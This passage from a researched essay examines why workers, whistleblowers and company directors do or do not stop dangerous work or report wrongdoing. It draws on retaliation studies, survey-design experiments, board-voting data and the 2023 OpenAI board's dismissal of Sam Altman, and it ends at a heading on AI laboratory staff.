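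Safety checklists had much less influence. All but one of the crews said that at least one item on that day's lists was impossible to follow. They carried on anyway, because the next crew would have faced the same impossible requirement. The only checklist requirement that led a crew to stop was for a rail observer on a job beside a railway. The operator remembered it without opening the list, and stopping made sense because the company could supply an observer.

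Crews also adjusted jobs instead of handing them over. One crew was looking for a blockage near a house, using old equipment that might have damaged the pipes. The crew considered passing the job to another crew with newer tools, but changed its plan to reduce the risk and carried on.

Havinga and colleagues argue that companies should offer workers another way to complete a job, rather than rely on assertiveness training and stop-work policies. This is good advice, but the study does not show that fear is unimportant elsewhere. Operators at this company said that managers took their concerns seriously and did not punish people who stopped because they were tired. Nobody asked them to justify handing over a job. In the two-threshold model, stopping already carried almost no personal penalty, much as it does for Toyota workers who pull the andon cord. The researchers also counted any job that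 a crew considered leaving unfinished at its planned time, so many of the stops had little to do with danger. Even at this company, crews kept going on urgent jobs when no replacement was available.

A drilling crew in the Gulf can't pass its well to another crew, but it can have other alternatives to a formal stop. At Macondo, the crew could have flushed the thick fluid out of the well and restarted the test, or asked Houston to review the readings. Either would have felt more like ordinary work. But people can also adjust a task to avoid an unwelcome result. When the drill pipe gave a bad reading, the crew switched to the kill line and accepted the better reading there.

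### The right to refuse

Many countries give workers a legal right to refuse dangerous work, even when a supervisor orders it. Unlike a company's stop-work policy, this right can give a worker a legal claim against the employer. But it often covers only an "imminent and serious danger", and a court may decide much later whether the danger qualified, so workers who refuse risk losing income if the court disagrees with them.

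Hilgert describes two cases in which refusing dangerous work went badly for the worker. Duane Carlson, a cement truck driver in Minnesota, refused to drive a truck after a mechanic and the company's safety director had confirmed that it had problems. The owner threatened him, and the company did not call him back after a seasonal layoff. He sued in 2003 and lost in 2008. Richard Gizbert, a London-based correspondent for ABC News, lost his job after refusing to go to a war zone. A tribunal awarded him £98,781 for unfair dismissal, but ABC appealed and the award fell to £60,000. The judges reasoned that safety law did not protect him because he had stayed in London and so had never been in danger. On that reasoning, a worker who avoids a danger by refusing to face it may lose legal protection for the refusal.

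Hilgert chose these cases to argue for stronger rights, and they can't show how often refusals end in dismissal. But they help explain why workers would rather keep quiet or look for another job. Hilgert adds that many see little chance of improving their conditions, so futility deters them as well as fear. Both deterrents are stronger for people on short contracts, whose employers can get rid of them by not renewing.

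Refusing as a group can work better than refusing alone. In August 2011, fewer than two dozen crane operators walked off the job at the Slovenian port of Koper, where some contract workers had reportedly worked several shifts in a row. They won new safety protections in a collective agreement, which also covered some of the workers with the least secure jobs at the port. A port can dismiss one crane operator fairly easily, but it can unload few ships if all its operators refuse to work.

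## What happened to people who reported wrongdoing

Researchers have better figures for people who reported fraud and other wrongdoing than for people who, like Carlson and Gizbert, refused dangerous work. Accusing an employer of breaking the law is more serious than halting a task, so whistleblowers probably fare worse than people who call safety stops. Their experience still helps in checking whether workers' fears are accurate.

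### Employees who exposed fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) identified who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that looked frivolous, and searched roughly 800 news articles on each remaining case. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, auditors exposed 10%, and 7% were exposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

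Ten of these 27 employees concealed their identity. Of the 17 whose names became known, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties. Many had to change industries, and often had to move to another town to escape harassment. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, said "he'll never get a job in Corporate America again".

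Journalists who exposed frauds did much better than employees who did. Their employers wanted the story and were not the subject of it. A year later, none of the 17 journalists in the study had moved to a worse job, compared with 12% of colleagues in similar posts, and 18% had moved to a better one, compared with 10% of colleagues.

The 82% represents only 14 people. Five of the 17 were involved in wrongful-dismissal suits, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had fired these employees for raising the fraud internally or whether the employees had exposed it in revenge for losing their jobs.

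Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, followed a much larger group. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue a company that has defrauded the American government and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. The researchers identified about 1,600 employees who brought such suits between 1994 and 2012, and tracked what happened to as many as 1,168 of them. According to the employees' lawsuits, companies fired more than a third of them, harassed about 16%, threatened about 10% and demoted about 6%. Companies retaliated in all but 21% of cases.

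Most of these careers recovered better than Bingham's lawyer would have predicted. Dey and colleagues found 89 of the employees on a professional networking site, and these employees had taken about a year on average to find new work. For 52% the next job was at least as good as the old one, for 10% it was worse, and 21% became self-employed. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile on such a site, so the researchers also searched public records. They compared whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3–8.6% lower, or $5,500–6,500 a year, when measured at intervals of up to ten years after the lawsuit. The whistleblowers were no more likely to go bankrupt, and the researchers found no meaningful difference in divorces.

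The income figures come from the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. Someone who took a large pay cut but did not move would show no loss, so the true losses may be bigger.

### Why estimates of retaliation differ

Beri and Baker's 30 well-known whistleblowers also suffered, though not all of them. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%, and at least four people received death threats. (The ranges arise because the record was unclear in some cases.)

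Ordinary employees describe much less retaliation. A CFA Institute article summarises the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, in which 45% of American workers had seen wrongdoing and 65% of those had reported it. Of those who reported it, 22% said they had experienced retaliation. Later rounds of the survey gave much higher rates, so 22% is best treated as a low estimate of the current rate.

| People studied | Share who said they met retaliation, or whose record showed it |
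|---|---|
| Named employees who exposed large corporate frauds (Dyck and colleagues) | 82% |
| Employees who sued under the False Claims Act (Dey and colleagues) | 79% |
| Well-known whistleblowers (Beri and Baker) | 57–67% |
| American workers who reported any wrongdoing, 2011 (CFA Institute) | 22% |

Much of the gap probably comes from who ends up in each group. An employee whose manager fixes the problem has little reason to sue or call a newspaper. Suppose 1,000 employees report a problem to a manager and 220 suffer retaliation. If one in five of those 220 then goes to an outsider, but only one in fifty of the other 780 does, about 60 people go outside, and 44 of them have suffered retaliation. A researcher who studied only those 60 would find a retaliation rate of nearly three-quarters, although the rate among all 1,000 was 22%.

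Studying well-known cases adds to this bias. Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit, and whistleblowers who lose their jobs are more newsworthy than those who keep them. Definitions of retaliation differ too, because survey respondents decide for themselves what counts, while people suing an employer have a reason to list every slight.

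All four groups leave out people who stayed silent, which may bias the figures the other way. If these people kept quiet because they knew their managers were vindictive, the rates among people who did report understate what would have happened to them. In the 2011 survey, 46% of those who saw wrongdoing and didn't report it gave fear of retaliation as a reason, or about 16% of everyone who saw wrongdoing. BriefGlance's *A Third of US Workers Fear Retaliation for Reporting Misconduct* describes a survey for the law firm Outten & Golden in which a third of more than 1,000 American workers said they would not report misconduct for fear of the consequences.

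Beri and Baker's whistleblowers were deterred about as often by doubt that anyone would act on their report as by fear of retaliation. Fear was a deterrent in 13 of the 18 cases where the researchers could judge it, and doubt was present in 12 of the 17 where they could judge that. All of these people reported anyway, so the figures can't show which worry keeps more people quiet. But the doubt was often justified among employees who sued under the False Claims Act. By their account, most companies ignored the problem when they raised it, and only 6% opened an internal investigation. Companies that ignored reports are probably overrepresented in this group, since employees whose companies investigated properly had less reason to sue.

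Someone who publicly accuses an employer of fraud can therefore expect trouble at work and may well lose their job, but will usually be able to continue their career. An employee who raises a concern with a manager probably runs a smaller risk. But even a 22% chance of retaliation is enough to keep many people quiet, particularly when someone else might speak up instead.

### Legal bans, rewards and anonymity

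After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which strengthened employees' protection against dismissal for reporting fraud and required listed companies to set up a channel for anonymous complaints about accounting. The share of exposed frauds that employees revealed then fell from 18% to 13%. This doesn't prove that the law failed, because auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, which would shrink everyone else's share even if just as many employees came forward. But Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protection helped. They suggest that it covers only a small part of what a whistleblower loses, because the company can still deny them promotion and colleagues can still shun them. Protecting a job is also of little use if the fraud bankrupts the company, and legal claims can take years, as Carlson's did.

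The evidence for paying whistleblowers is stronger. Rewards under the False Claims Act are available mainly in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those elsewhere. The difference remained after they accounted for how heavily each industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. Three whistleblowers in their sample collected $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

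People who report wrongdoing find it hard to make money from doing so outside such schemes. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to profit by betting against its shares, but stopped when he realised that this broke insider-trading rules. He then gave information to a professional short seller, who paid him nothing, and to a newspaper, which refused to pay. A lawyer for shareholders gave him a small consulting contract.

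Healthcare may differ from other industries in ways that nobody measured, so Dey and colleagues tested the effect of rewards using three appeals-court rulings that had increased them in some parts of the country at different times. Courts in those areas received 6.9% more whistleblower lawsuits afterwards. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, which suggests that the information was worth pursuing, and a larger share of cases ended in a settlement. Employees were no less likely to raise the problem inside the company first. The study found neither the flood of worthless claims nor the drop in internal reports that critics of rewards had predicted.

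Dey and colleagues estimate that a whistleblower can expect to receive about $140,000, equal to more than 20 years of the income loss they measured. That is an average over uncertain outcomes, and payment can take many years. An award is much less likely under the SEC's own reward scheme. Beri and Baker cite figures showing that the scheme received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, when 47 people got an award.

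Rewards would do less for safety stops, because they depend on proof and few correct stops are proved right. In the two-threshold model, if one correct stop in five is proved right, raising the credit for such a stop from 1 unit to 20 lowers the starting personal threshold from 56% to 27%. If every correct stop were proved right, the same reward would lower it to 8%. A stop that prevents an accident also produces no fine that could fund a reward.

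Anonymity protects people whether or not they can prove anything, but it is hard to keep. Only four of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers are known to have sought it, and two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Some people go public so that their employer can't punish them unnoticed. In a small team, anonymity may give very little protection. If only three engineers have seen a worrying log, a vindictive manager can guess which of them complained about it or punish all three.

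### Hiding a reporter among random investigations

Even perfect secrecy may not protect a person who reports wrongdoing, because the manager can tell from the investigation that someone talked. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analyse this problem as a game with three players. In a company, these could be head office, a plant manager who may be breaking the rules, and a worker who knows about it.

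A manager can warn a worker that any investigation will end badly for the worker. This threat is very effective if head office investigates only when someone reports, because workers then know that reporting is certain to expose them and that they will be safe if they keep quiet. The manager never has to carry out the threat against a worker who believes it, since that worker stays silent. Head office receives no complaints and may conclude that the plant is well run.

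Head office can weaken a manager's threat to punish workers who report by sometimes investigating when nobody has reported anything. An investigation is then only weak evidence that the worker reported. Staying silent also no longer guarantees safety, because a manager who punishes the worker after every investigation will sometimes punish one who said nothing. Head office therefore has to tie its investigations less closely to reports than it would like, since workers may stop reporting if it investigates only when they do.

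Suppose a company has 100 plant managers, each with one worker who knows how the plant is run, and five of those workers report wrongdoing. Head office investigates their five managers and some of the other 95, chosen at random.

| Share of the other 95 managers investigated at random | Total investigations | Chance that any given one followed a report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100% |
| 20% | 24 | 21% |
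| 40% | 43 | 12% |
| 60% | 62 | 8% |

The first 19 random investigations provide most of the protection. Suppose a manager who is certain who reported would inflict 10 units of harm on that worker, and a less certain manager would inflict proportionately less. With no random investigations, a worker who reports suffers 10 units of harm and one who stays silent suffers none. When head office investigates 20% of the others, an investigation brings the worker about 2.1 units of harm whether or not they reported. A silent worker has a 20% chance of this harm, or about 0.4 units on average, so reporting adds only about 1.7 units.

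Managers must know that head office investigates at random, or they will keep blaming the worker. Investigators must also behave the same way everywhere, because one who walks straight to the right filing cabinet reveals that someone reported. The protection weakens as more people use it. If 20 workers report and head office still investigates 20% of the other managers, 56% of investigations follow a report. In the original example, 19 of the 24 investigations are of managers nobody has accused, which is practical for a quick inspection but not for a month-long audit. Random pauses in an AI training run would have a similar drawback.

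### The garment-factory experiment

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a related idea on workers at two garment factories in Bangladesh. The factories' owner, which employed more than 25,000 people, wanted to know how supervisors treated its workers. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. About four in five of the workers were women, and 93% of the managers were men.

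The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey. In the ordinary version, the interviewer recorded the worker's answer. In the other, the survey system kept every "yes" but changed a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes". Interviewers explained this beforehand and told workers that anyone who said "yes" would not be the only one. If the data leaked, a supervisor who saw a "yes" beside a worker's name couldn't know whether the worker had said it.

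The researchers could still work out how many people had complained. If 6 workers in 100 say "yes", the system also records about 19 of the other 94 as "yes", making 25 in all, so only about one recorded "yes" in four is genuine. Subtracting the built-in 20% from the recorded 25% and dividing by 0.8 gives roughly the original 6%.

| Harassment by a supervisor in the past year | Reported when asked directly | Increase with added noise | Relative increase |
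|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

The relative increases for physical and sexual harassment look large partly because so few workers reported either when asked directly. Still, an extra four or five workers in every hundred is a large change to get from one paragraph of explanation and some false answers. Reported threats rose by 12 points among men and about 3 among women.

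Nobody could check whether the extra complaints were true, but Boudreau and colleagues tested whether confusion could explain them. About 9% of the workers who heard the explanation got at least one question about it wrong, and counting all of those workers' answers as "no" still left increases of nearly four points. The survey also asked everyone directly, with no added noise, whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. The two groups answered this question alike, which suggests that the protection encouraged people to speak and that they knew when it no longer applied.

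Other ways of reassuring workers did much less. Some interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies, and some left out questions about the worker's team and supervisor, but neither change reliably increased complaints across the three kinds of harassment. Older survey methods ask respondents to add the noise themselves, for example by rolling a die and saying "yes" on certain numbers. Frightened people often ignore the die and give the safe answer, which again exposes anyone who says "yes". The factory survey avoided this by having the system change the answers.

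The experiment is good evidence that fear of exposure had kept these workers quiet, because the noise made it safer to complain without making the company any more likely to act. The company received only overall results, so the experiment does not show what happens when a complaint leads to an investigation. An employer can hardly dismiss a supervisor over an answer that is probably false. The method can help estimate how many engineers think a project is unsafe, but it cannot help an individual engineer who wants to stop the project immediately.

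### Complaints that wait for a match

Fear of being the only accuser calls for a different remedy. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) propose that a trusted third party hold a complaint and pass it on only if someone else complains about the same person, so that no accuser is alone when the accusation becomes known. They discuss using such escrows for reports of sexual harassment and for corporate and public whistleblowing.

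Callisto, a non-profit, runs an escrow that holds complaints from survivors of sexual assault at American universities. It reports that 15% of the entries submitted for matching in a two-year pilot produced a match. *Callisto*, a blog post by the law firm Dordulian Law Group, puts the figure at about one in 40 of the survivors who opted in. The figures use different units and may cover different periods, but by either measure most complaints stay in the escrow. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) argue in *Callisto* that the approach offers survivors a new route to justice where traditional systems have failed them.

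Matching would have helped few of the garment workers. In teams where at least one worker reported sexual harassment, the chance that a second did was only 8%. It was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. The researchers had usable answers from only about seven workers in each team, so they will have missed some matches, but most of these workers would still have been left waiting for a second person to complain.

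Waiting for several accusers can also change how offenders behave. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) presents a theoretical model of a court that adds up several accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one offence. If conviction brings a severe punishment, offenders in the model act so that if one witness has something to report, another is less likely to. This can make witnesses' reports almost worthless as evidence.

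Safety concerns are in some ways better suited to an escrow than harassment is, because a single danger often worries several people. If each engineer in the Thiokol meeting could have privately registered an objection to the Challenger launch, to be revealed once three others had also objected, the executives would have learned within minutes how many disagreed. An escrow is more dangerous when only one person has noticed the problem, because the complaint stays hidden while the work goes on.

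## Directors and managers who try to stop a company's plans

Independent directors, who sit on a company's board but do not work for the company, rarely vote against management, even though they seem well placed to object to a dangerous plan. Unlike the engineers at Thiokol, who could only argue, they have a vote. Most also earn their living elsewhere, and no single executive can dismiss them. But directors who vote against management can expect a cooler welcome from people whose companionship they value.

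### Directors who cross their peers

Westphal and Khanna (2003), in *Keeping Directors In Line*, surveyed directors and chief executives of large American companies about changes that gave boards more control over management, such as dismissing the chief executive or splitting the jobs of chief executive and chair. Directors who had taken part in such a change at one company were treated more coldly on the other boards they sat on. Fellow directors left them out of informal meetings, asked for their opinion less often and did not follow up on their remarks. Westphal and Khanna call this social distancing. Directors who had experienced it were less likely to take part in similar changes later.

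The people who shunned these directors had often lost nothing themselves, because the change had happened at a different company. Directors who push for reform may be more abrasive than average, so colleagues might have avoided them anyway. But abrasiveness makes the directors' later retreat harder to explain, since an abrasive person has no obvious reason to become more obliging.

Votes are better evidence than surveys, which depend on what directors choose to admit. In 2004 China's stock-market regulator began requiring listed companies to publish how each independent director voted, with the names and reasons of those who dissented. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) collected all 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted against. The proposals came from 609 board meetings. Only 5.9% of independent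 directors ever dissented, and they did so at roughly 0.6% of meetings. On most of the contested proposals, only one director dissented.

Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted differently on the same proposal, so a bad proposal or a badly run company can't explain the differences they found. Chinese directors serve three-year terms, and no more than two at any one company. A first-term director needs management's goodwill to get a second term, while a second-term director can't be reappointed there. When independent directors split on a proposal, an average of 34% of them dissented, and first-term directors were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than their second-term colleagues.

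This is some of the better evidence that anticipated fallout keeps people quiet. Both groups of directors faced the same proposal and the same slim chance of blocking it, so futility should have discouraged them equally. The gap between the groups remained after Jiang and colleagues accounted for how long each director had served in the industry, which makes it less likely that second-term directors were just better at recognising a bad deal. However, years in an industry are only a rough guide to what someone knows about one company.

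Directors dissented less if they came from the same province as the chief executive, or had once shared an employer or a university with them. Lawyers dissented most, probably because they understood how a fraud could hurt them, and the heads of other companies dissented least. Directors were more likely to dissent if newspapers mentioned them more often or they sat on more boards. Among directors with some press coverage, younger ones dissented much more than older ones, but age made almost no difference among directors who held no other board seat. Having a long career ahead seems to encourage dissent mainly in people who already have a reputation to protect.

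The first-term directors' caution had some basis, as these simple comparisons show.

| What happened to the director | Dissenters | Directors who did not dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Won reappointment | 44.6% | 55.6% |
| Left before the term ended | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Average number of seats lost at other companies (dissenters with several seats, and their fellow directors there) | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The last row shows that dissenters lost seats on the boards where they had objected but kept their seats on other boards. This suggests that they were not simply leaving boards in general. The extra early departures were mostly among younger and less well-known directors.

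Over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more board seats at other companies than colleagues who had sat on the same board and voted yes. If a first-term director's dissent really causes both losses in the table, that director loses between 0.11 and 0.15 of a seat, which roughly cancels this modest gain. A second-term director has no reappointment to lose, so keeps the gain.

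Dissent also gave directors some protection from the regulator. When a company was caught breaking the rules, the authorities penalised about 44% of its independent directors. The estimated chance fell to 31% for those who had dissented on a related proposal, although the statistical evidence for that drop is fairly weak. This protection may explain why directors vote against proposals even though 92% of the contested ones pass. The incentive is awkward for accident prevention, because a recorded objection can protect a director even if the plan goes ahead.

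The objections did have effects outside the boardroom. Share prices fell by 2.0–2.6% on average around the announcement, banks lent the companies less, and the regulator nearly always opened an investigation. Managers seem to have anticipated this. Second-term directors dissented more than first-term colleagues on the same board, but Jiang and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared different companies. They think managers hold back doubtful proposals from boards that are likely to object. If so, the power to dissent stops some plans before they reach a vote, and counting dissents understates its value.

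Another study of Chinese boards is less encouraging. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation* finds that investors value directors who challenge management, but that these directors tend to lose more directorships and gain no long-run reward. It suggests this is because many Chinese companies prefer lax monitors. The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Jiang and colleagues followed individual votes, whereas the other study followed formal opinions that a board's independent directors issue jointly, which don't show who led an objection and who merely signed it. Either way, the two studies don't justify promising directors that they will benefit from speaking up.

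Staying silent can also damage a director's career if the harm comes to light. Fich and Shivdasani (2007), in *Financial fraud, director reputation, and shareholder wealth*, studied outside directors of American companies that faced shareholder lawsuits over fraud. These directors left the sued company's board no faster than usual, but they lost a significant number of seats on other companies' boards. They lost more when the allegations were severe and when they had more responsibility for catching fraud. Companies with stronger governance were more likely to drop them, and those companies' share prices rose when they left.

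Together with the Chinese votes, this suggests that companies tend to punish directors who object and forgive those who missed a fraud, while outsiders tend to do the opposite. In the two-threshold model, a director's personal penalty for a stop that is never proved right comes mostly from inside the boardroom. Credit for a correct stop and blame for a missed one come mostly from outsiders, who can give them only if they find out how the director voted.

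### Managers who have to cancel their own projects

Directors vote on other people's plans, but a manager who ought to cancel a failing project has often championed it for years. Researchers use the term "escalation of commitment" for the tendency to keep putting money into such a project despite clear signs that quitting would be better.

Barry Staw, an organisational psychologist, first demonstrated in 1976 that people put more money into a failing choice when they made it themselves. Business students played a company's financial vice-president and gave $10 million of research money to one of two divisions. Staw told some of them that their chosen division was doing badly, then asked them to divide another $20 million between the two. They gave the failing division about $13 million. Students who had inherited the same choice from someone else gave it less.

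A project's sponsor may be harder to persuade to stop it than an engineer on call. An engineer whose stop proves correct earns some credit, but a sponsor may lose credit, because the stop also shows that the project was a mistake. In the earlier arithmetic, the engineer's personal threshold was 33% with the starting values and every correct stop vindicated. If a vindicated sponsor loses one unit of credit instead of earning one, the threshold is 50%. Better evidence after the event therefore encourages a sponsor less than an engineer.

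Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested remedies on senior executives instead of students. In controlled experiments, executives deciding whether to drop a new product that was failing after its launch showed a strong bias towards carrying on. The researchers then tried five ways of reducing this bias. Giving the executives better information did little, and so did asking them at launch to set their own rule for when to stop. Committing them in advance to a predetermined rule and handing the decision to somebody new both worked better, but neither removed the bias entirely.

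The most useful result here is the contrast between rules that managers set themselves and rules that others set for them. Managers who wrote a rule can easily feel entitled to reinterpret it, or may have made it lenient, whereas a rule set by someone else is harder to argue with. But the airlines' experience suggests that an outside rule may not be enough. Pilots have a stopping rule set by others, yet most still land when their approach is unstable.

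A new decision-maker helps because newcomers don't lose face when they cancel the project and haven't spent months persuading themselves that it will succeed. These experiments can't separate the two effects. The difference hardly matters for designing a procedure, but it matters more for diagnosing why a sponsor won't cancel, because protecting the sponsor from blame would address only the fear of losing face.

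In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Staw tested gentler remedies for escalation. People who expected to answer for how they made a decision escalated less, while those who expected to answer for its results escalated more. Reducing the threat to a person's self-image also seemed to help. The finding about results has not held up well, though teachers of management have often repeated it. If it were true, companies that hold managers to outcomes to make them careful could instead make them escalate more. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an online record of attempts to repeat the experiment, lists a 2021 attempt as a failure. That team kept its materials and procedure as close to the original as it could and found no such effects. It then ran a second experiment that put even more stress on accountability.

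Staw's original experiment has fared somewhat better, but not well. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists two attempts to repeat it. The first, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), found no sign of escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT classes the second, *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022), as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans before collecting data, found partial support for Staw.

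In 2012, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that personal responsibility does increase escalation. But pooling can't correct for unpublished experiments that found no effect, and the failed replications came later, so it would be a mistake to assume that every manager will escalate.

Studies of real organisations give some support for changing the decision-maker. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that banks recognised and wrote off more bad loans after senior managers had left. The obvious explanation is that the managers who made the loans couldn't bring themselves to give up on them, but new executives also have a selfish reason to declare losses early, since their predecessors get the blame and later profits look better by comparison. In 1989 Dunegan, a management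 researcher, tested the same advice in a working organisation. He found only conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones, and none for the idea that people give up more easily when failure carries less risk.

Having a newcomer make the decision is a sensible precaution, though its benefit is uncertain. It is also easy to arrange: a laboratory could let someone who did not start a training run decide whether to resume it after a pause. But newcomers depend on the sponsor to tell them what is going on, and this problem was central to the best-known attempt by directors to use their power over an AI company.

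### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Its announcement said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that the directors no longer had confidence in him. The board did not announce a safety stop, halt a training run, withdraw a product or name a danger.

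Many people assumed that safety was the hidden reason for Altman's dismissal, partly because of how OpenAI was set up. A non-profit controlled the business, and its directors had to put the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity ahead of any duty to investors. Four of the six directors voted for the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who lost his place as chair and resigned the same day.

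The directors rejected the assumption. Less than two weeks later, Toner wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for a few days, also said that the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety.

#### What the directors had been told

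The fullest inside account comes from Sutskever's sworn testimony of October 2025, in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Sutskever said that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the request of the independent directors. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence was screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the directors the memo in a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on second-hand accounts without checking all of them.

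Sutskever also said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until the board no longer had a majority friendly to Altman. He believed he knew what was wrong, but he seems to have waited more because he expected a vote to fail than because he was afraid.

Some of the complaints about candour did involve safety. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey writes that Altman told directors in late 2022 that an internal safety board had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had tested a version of the model in India without the safety board's approval, and that McCauley heard about it from an employee. In a podcast interview in May 2024,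 Toner said that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

A board can't judge well when to stop anything if it can't rely on what it hears about safety reviews. In terms of the two thresholds, the directors' complaint was that they could not estimate the probability of danger. The dismissal was therefore relevant to safety, but it was not a safety stop. This difference mattered in the days that followed because the directors had no particular hazard to point to.

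Toner described fear among the executives, saying that people at the company were scared to go against Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with the decision of a rival, Anthropic, to hold back its own chatbot. Toner said that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Altman did not concede this, but wrote in March 2024 that he should have handled his conflict with a former director "with more grace and care".

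#### Five days

The directors had told almost nobody in advance that they would remove Altman. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, heard shortly before the public did. When executives and staff demanded examples of Altman's dishonesty, the board declined to give any. Sutskever testified that he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. According to the letter, the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission". Sutskever later said that Toner had made a remark to that effect. The remark was a defensible reading of the non-profit's duties,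 but it gave staff no reason to wait for an explanation.

Staff also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if Altman left. Nobody can tell from the letter how many people signed out of loyalty, how many for the money, and how many because their colleagues had signed. Many of them would have been angry anyway about a decision announced without reasons.

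Late on 21 November the company announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed on. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024, but not a full report. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman rejoined the board. In May, Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that OpenAI could not be trusted to govern itself. Taylor and Summers replied that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

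The two sides disagree more about how serious the events were than about what happened. Even by the former directors' account, much of the evidence was small deceptions that matter as a pattern, and a pattern is hard to demonstrate in a weekend to several hundred people who like the person concerned.

#### What the directors lost, and what others may have learned

Three of the four lost their seats on OpenAI's board, but all four continued their careers. Toner stayed at Georgetown and became interim head of her research centre in 2025. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion within a year. Dissenters in the Chinese votes similarly lost their place at the company they had challenged but kept their standing elsewhere. Four people are too few to prove much, and Sutskever, as a celebrated scientist, is not a typical director.

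A later director could reasonably conclude from the episode that a vote against a popular chief executive is worthless, and has more reason to worry about that than about personal ruin. The board had the legal power to act, and WilmerHale confirmed that it had used that power properly. People with no formal authority over the board overrode it anyway, because they could take the company's staff and money elsewhere.

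That conclusion probably goes too far, because the directors made several choices that weakened their position. They kept their plan secret to stop Altman from blocking it, which left them without allies once he was gone. They chose the most drastic measure available. They also gave no reasons, whereas a Chinese director who dissents must publish them, which draws a regulator's attention. If the directors had written an explanation and had a few senior executives ready to defend it in public, the board might have lasted longer than five days, though it might still have lost.

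OpenAI's directors now have a narrower power, which the company agreed to with the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it restructured in October 2025. A safety committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can require changes and can halt the release of a model. If it did halt a release, it would have to justify its judgment about that one model, and the chief executive would keep the job, so staff would have much less reason to leave. But the committee still depends on managers to tell it which safety reviews have taken place, and the directors in 2023 said they could not rely on managers for that.

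## AI laboratory staff who raised concerns

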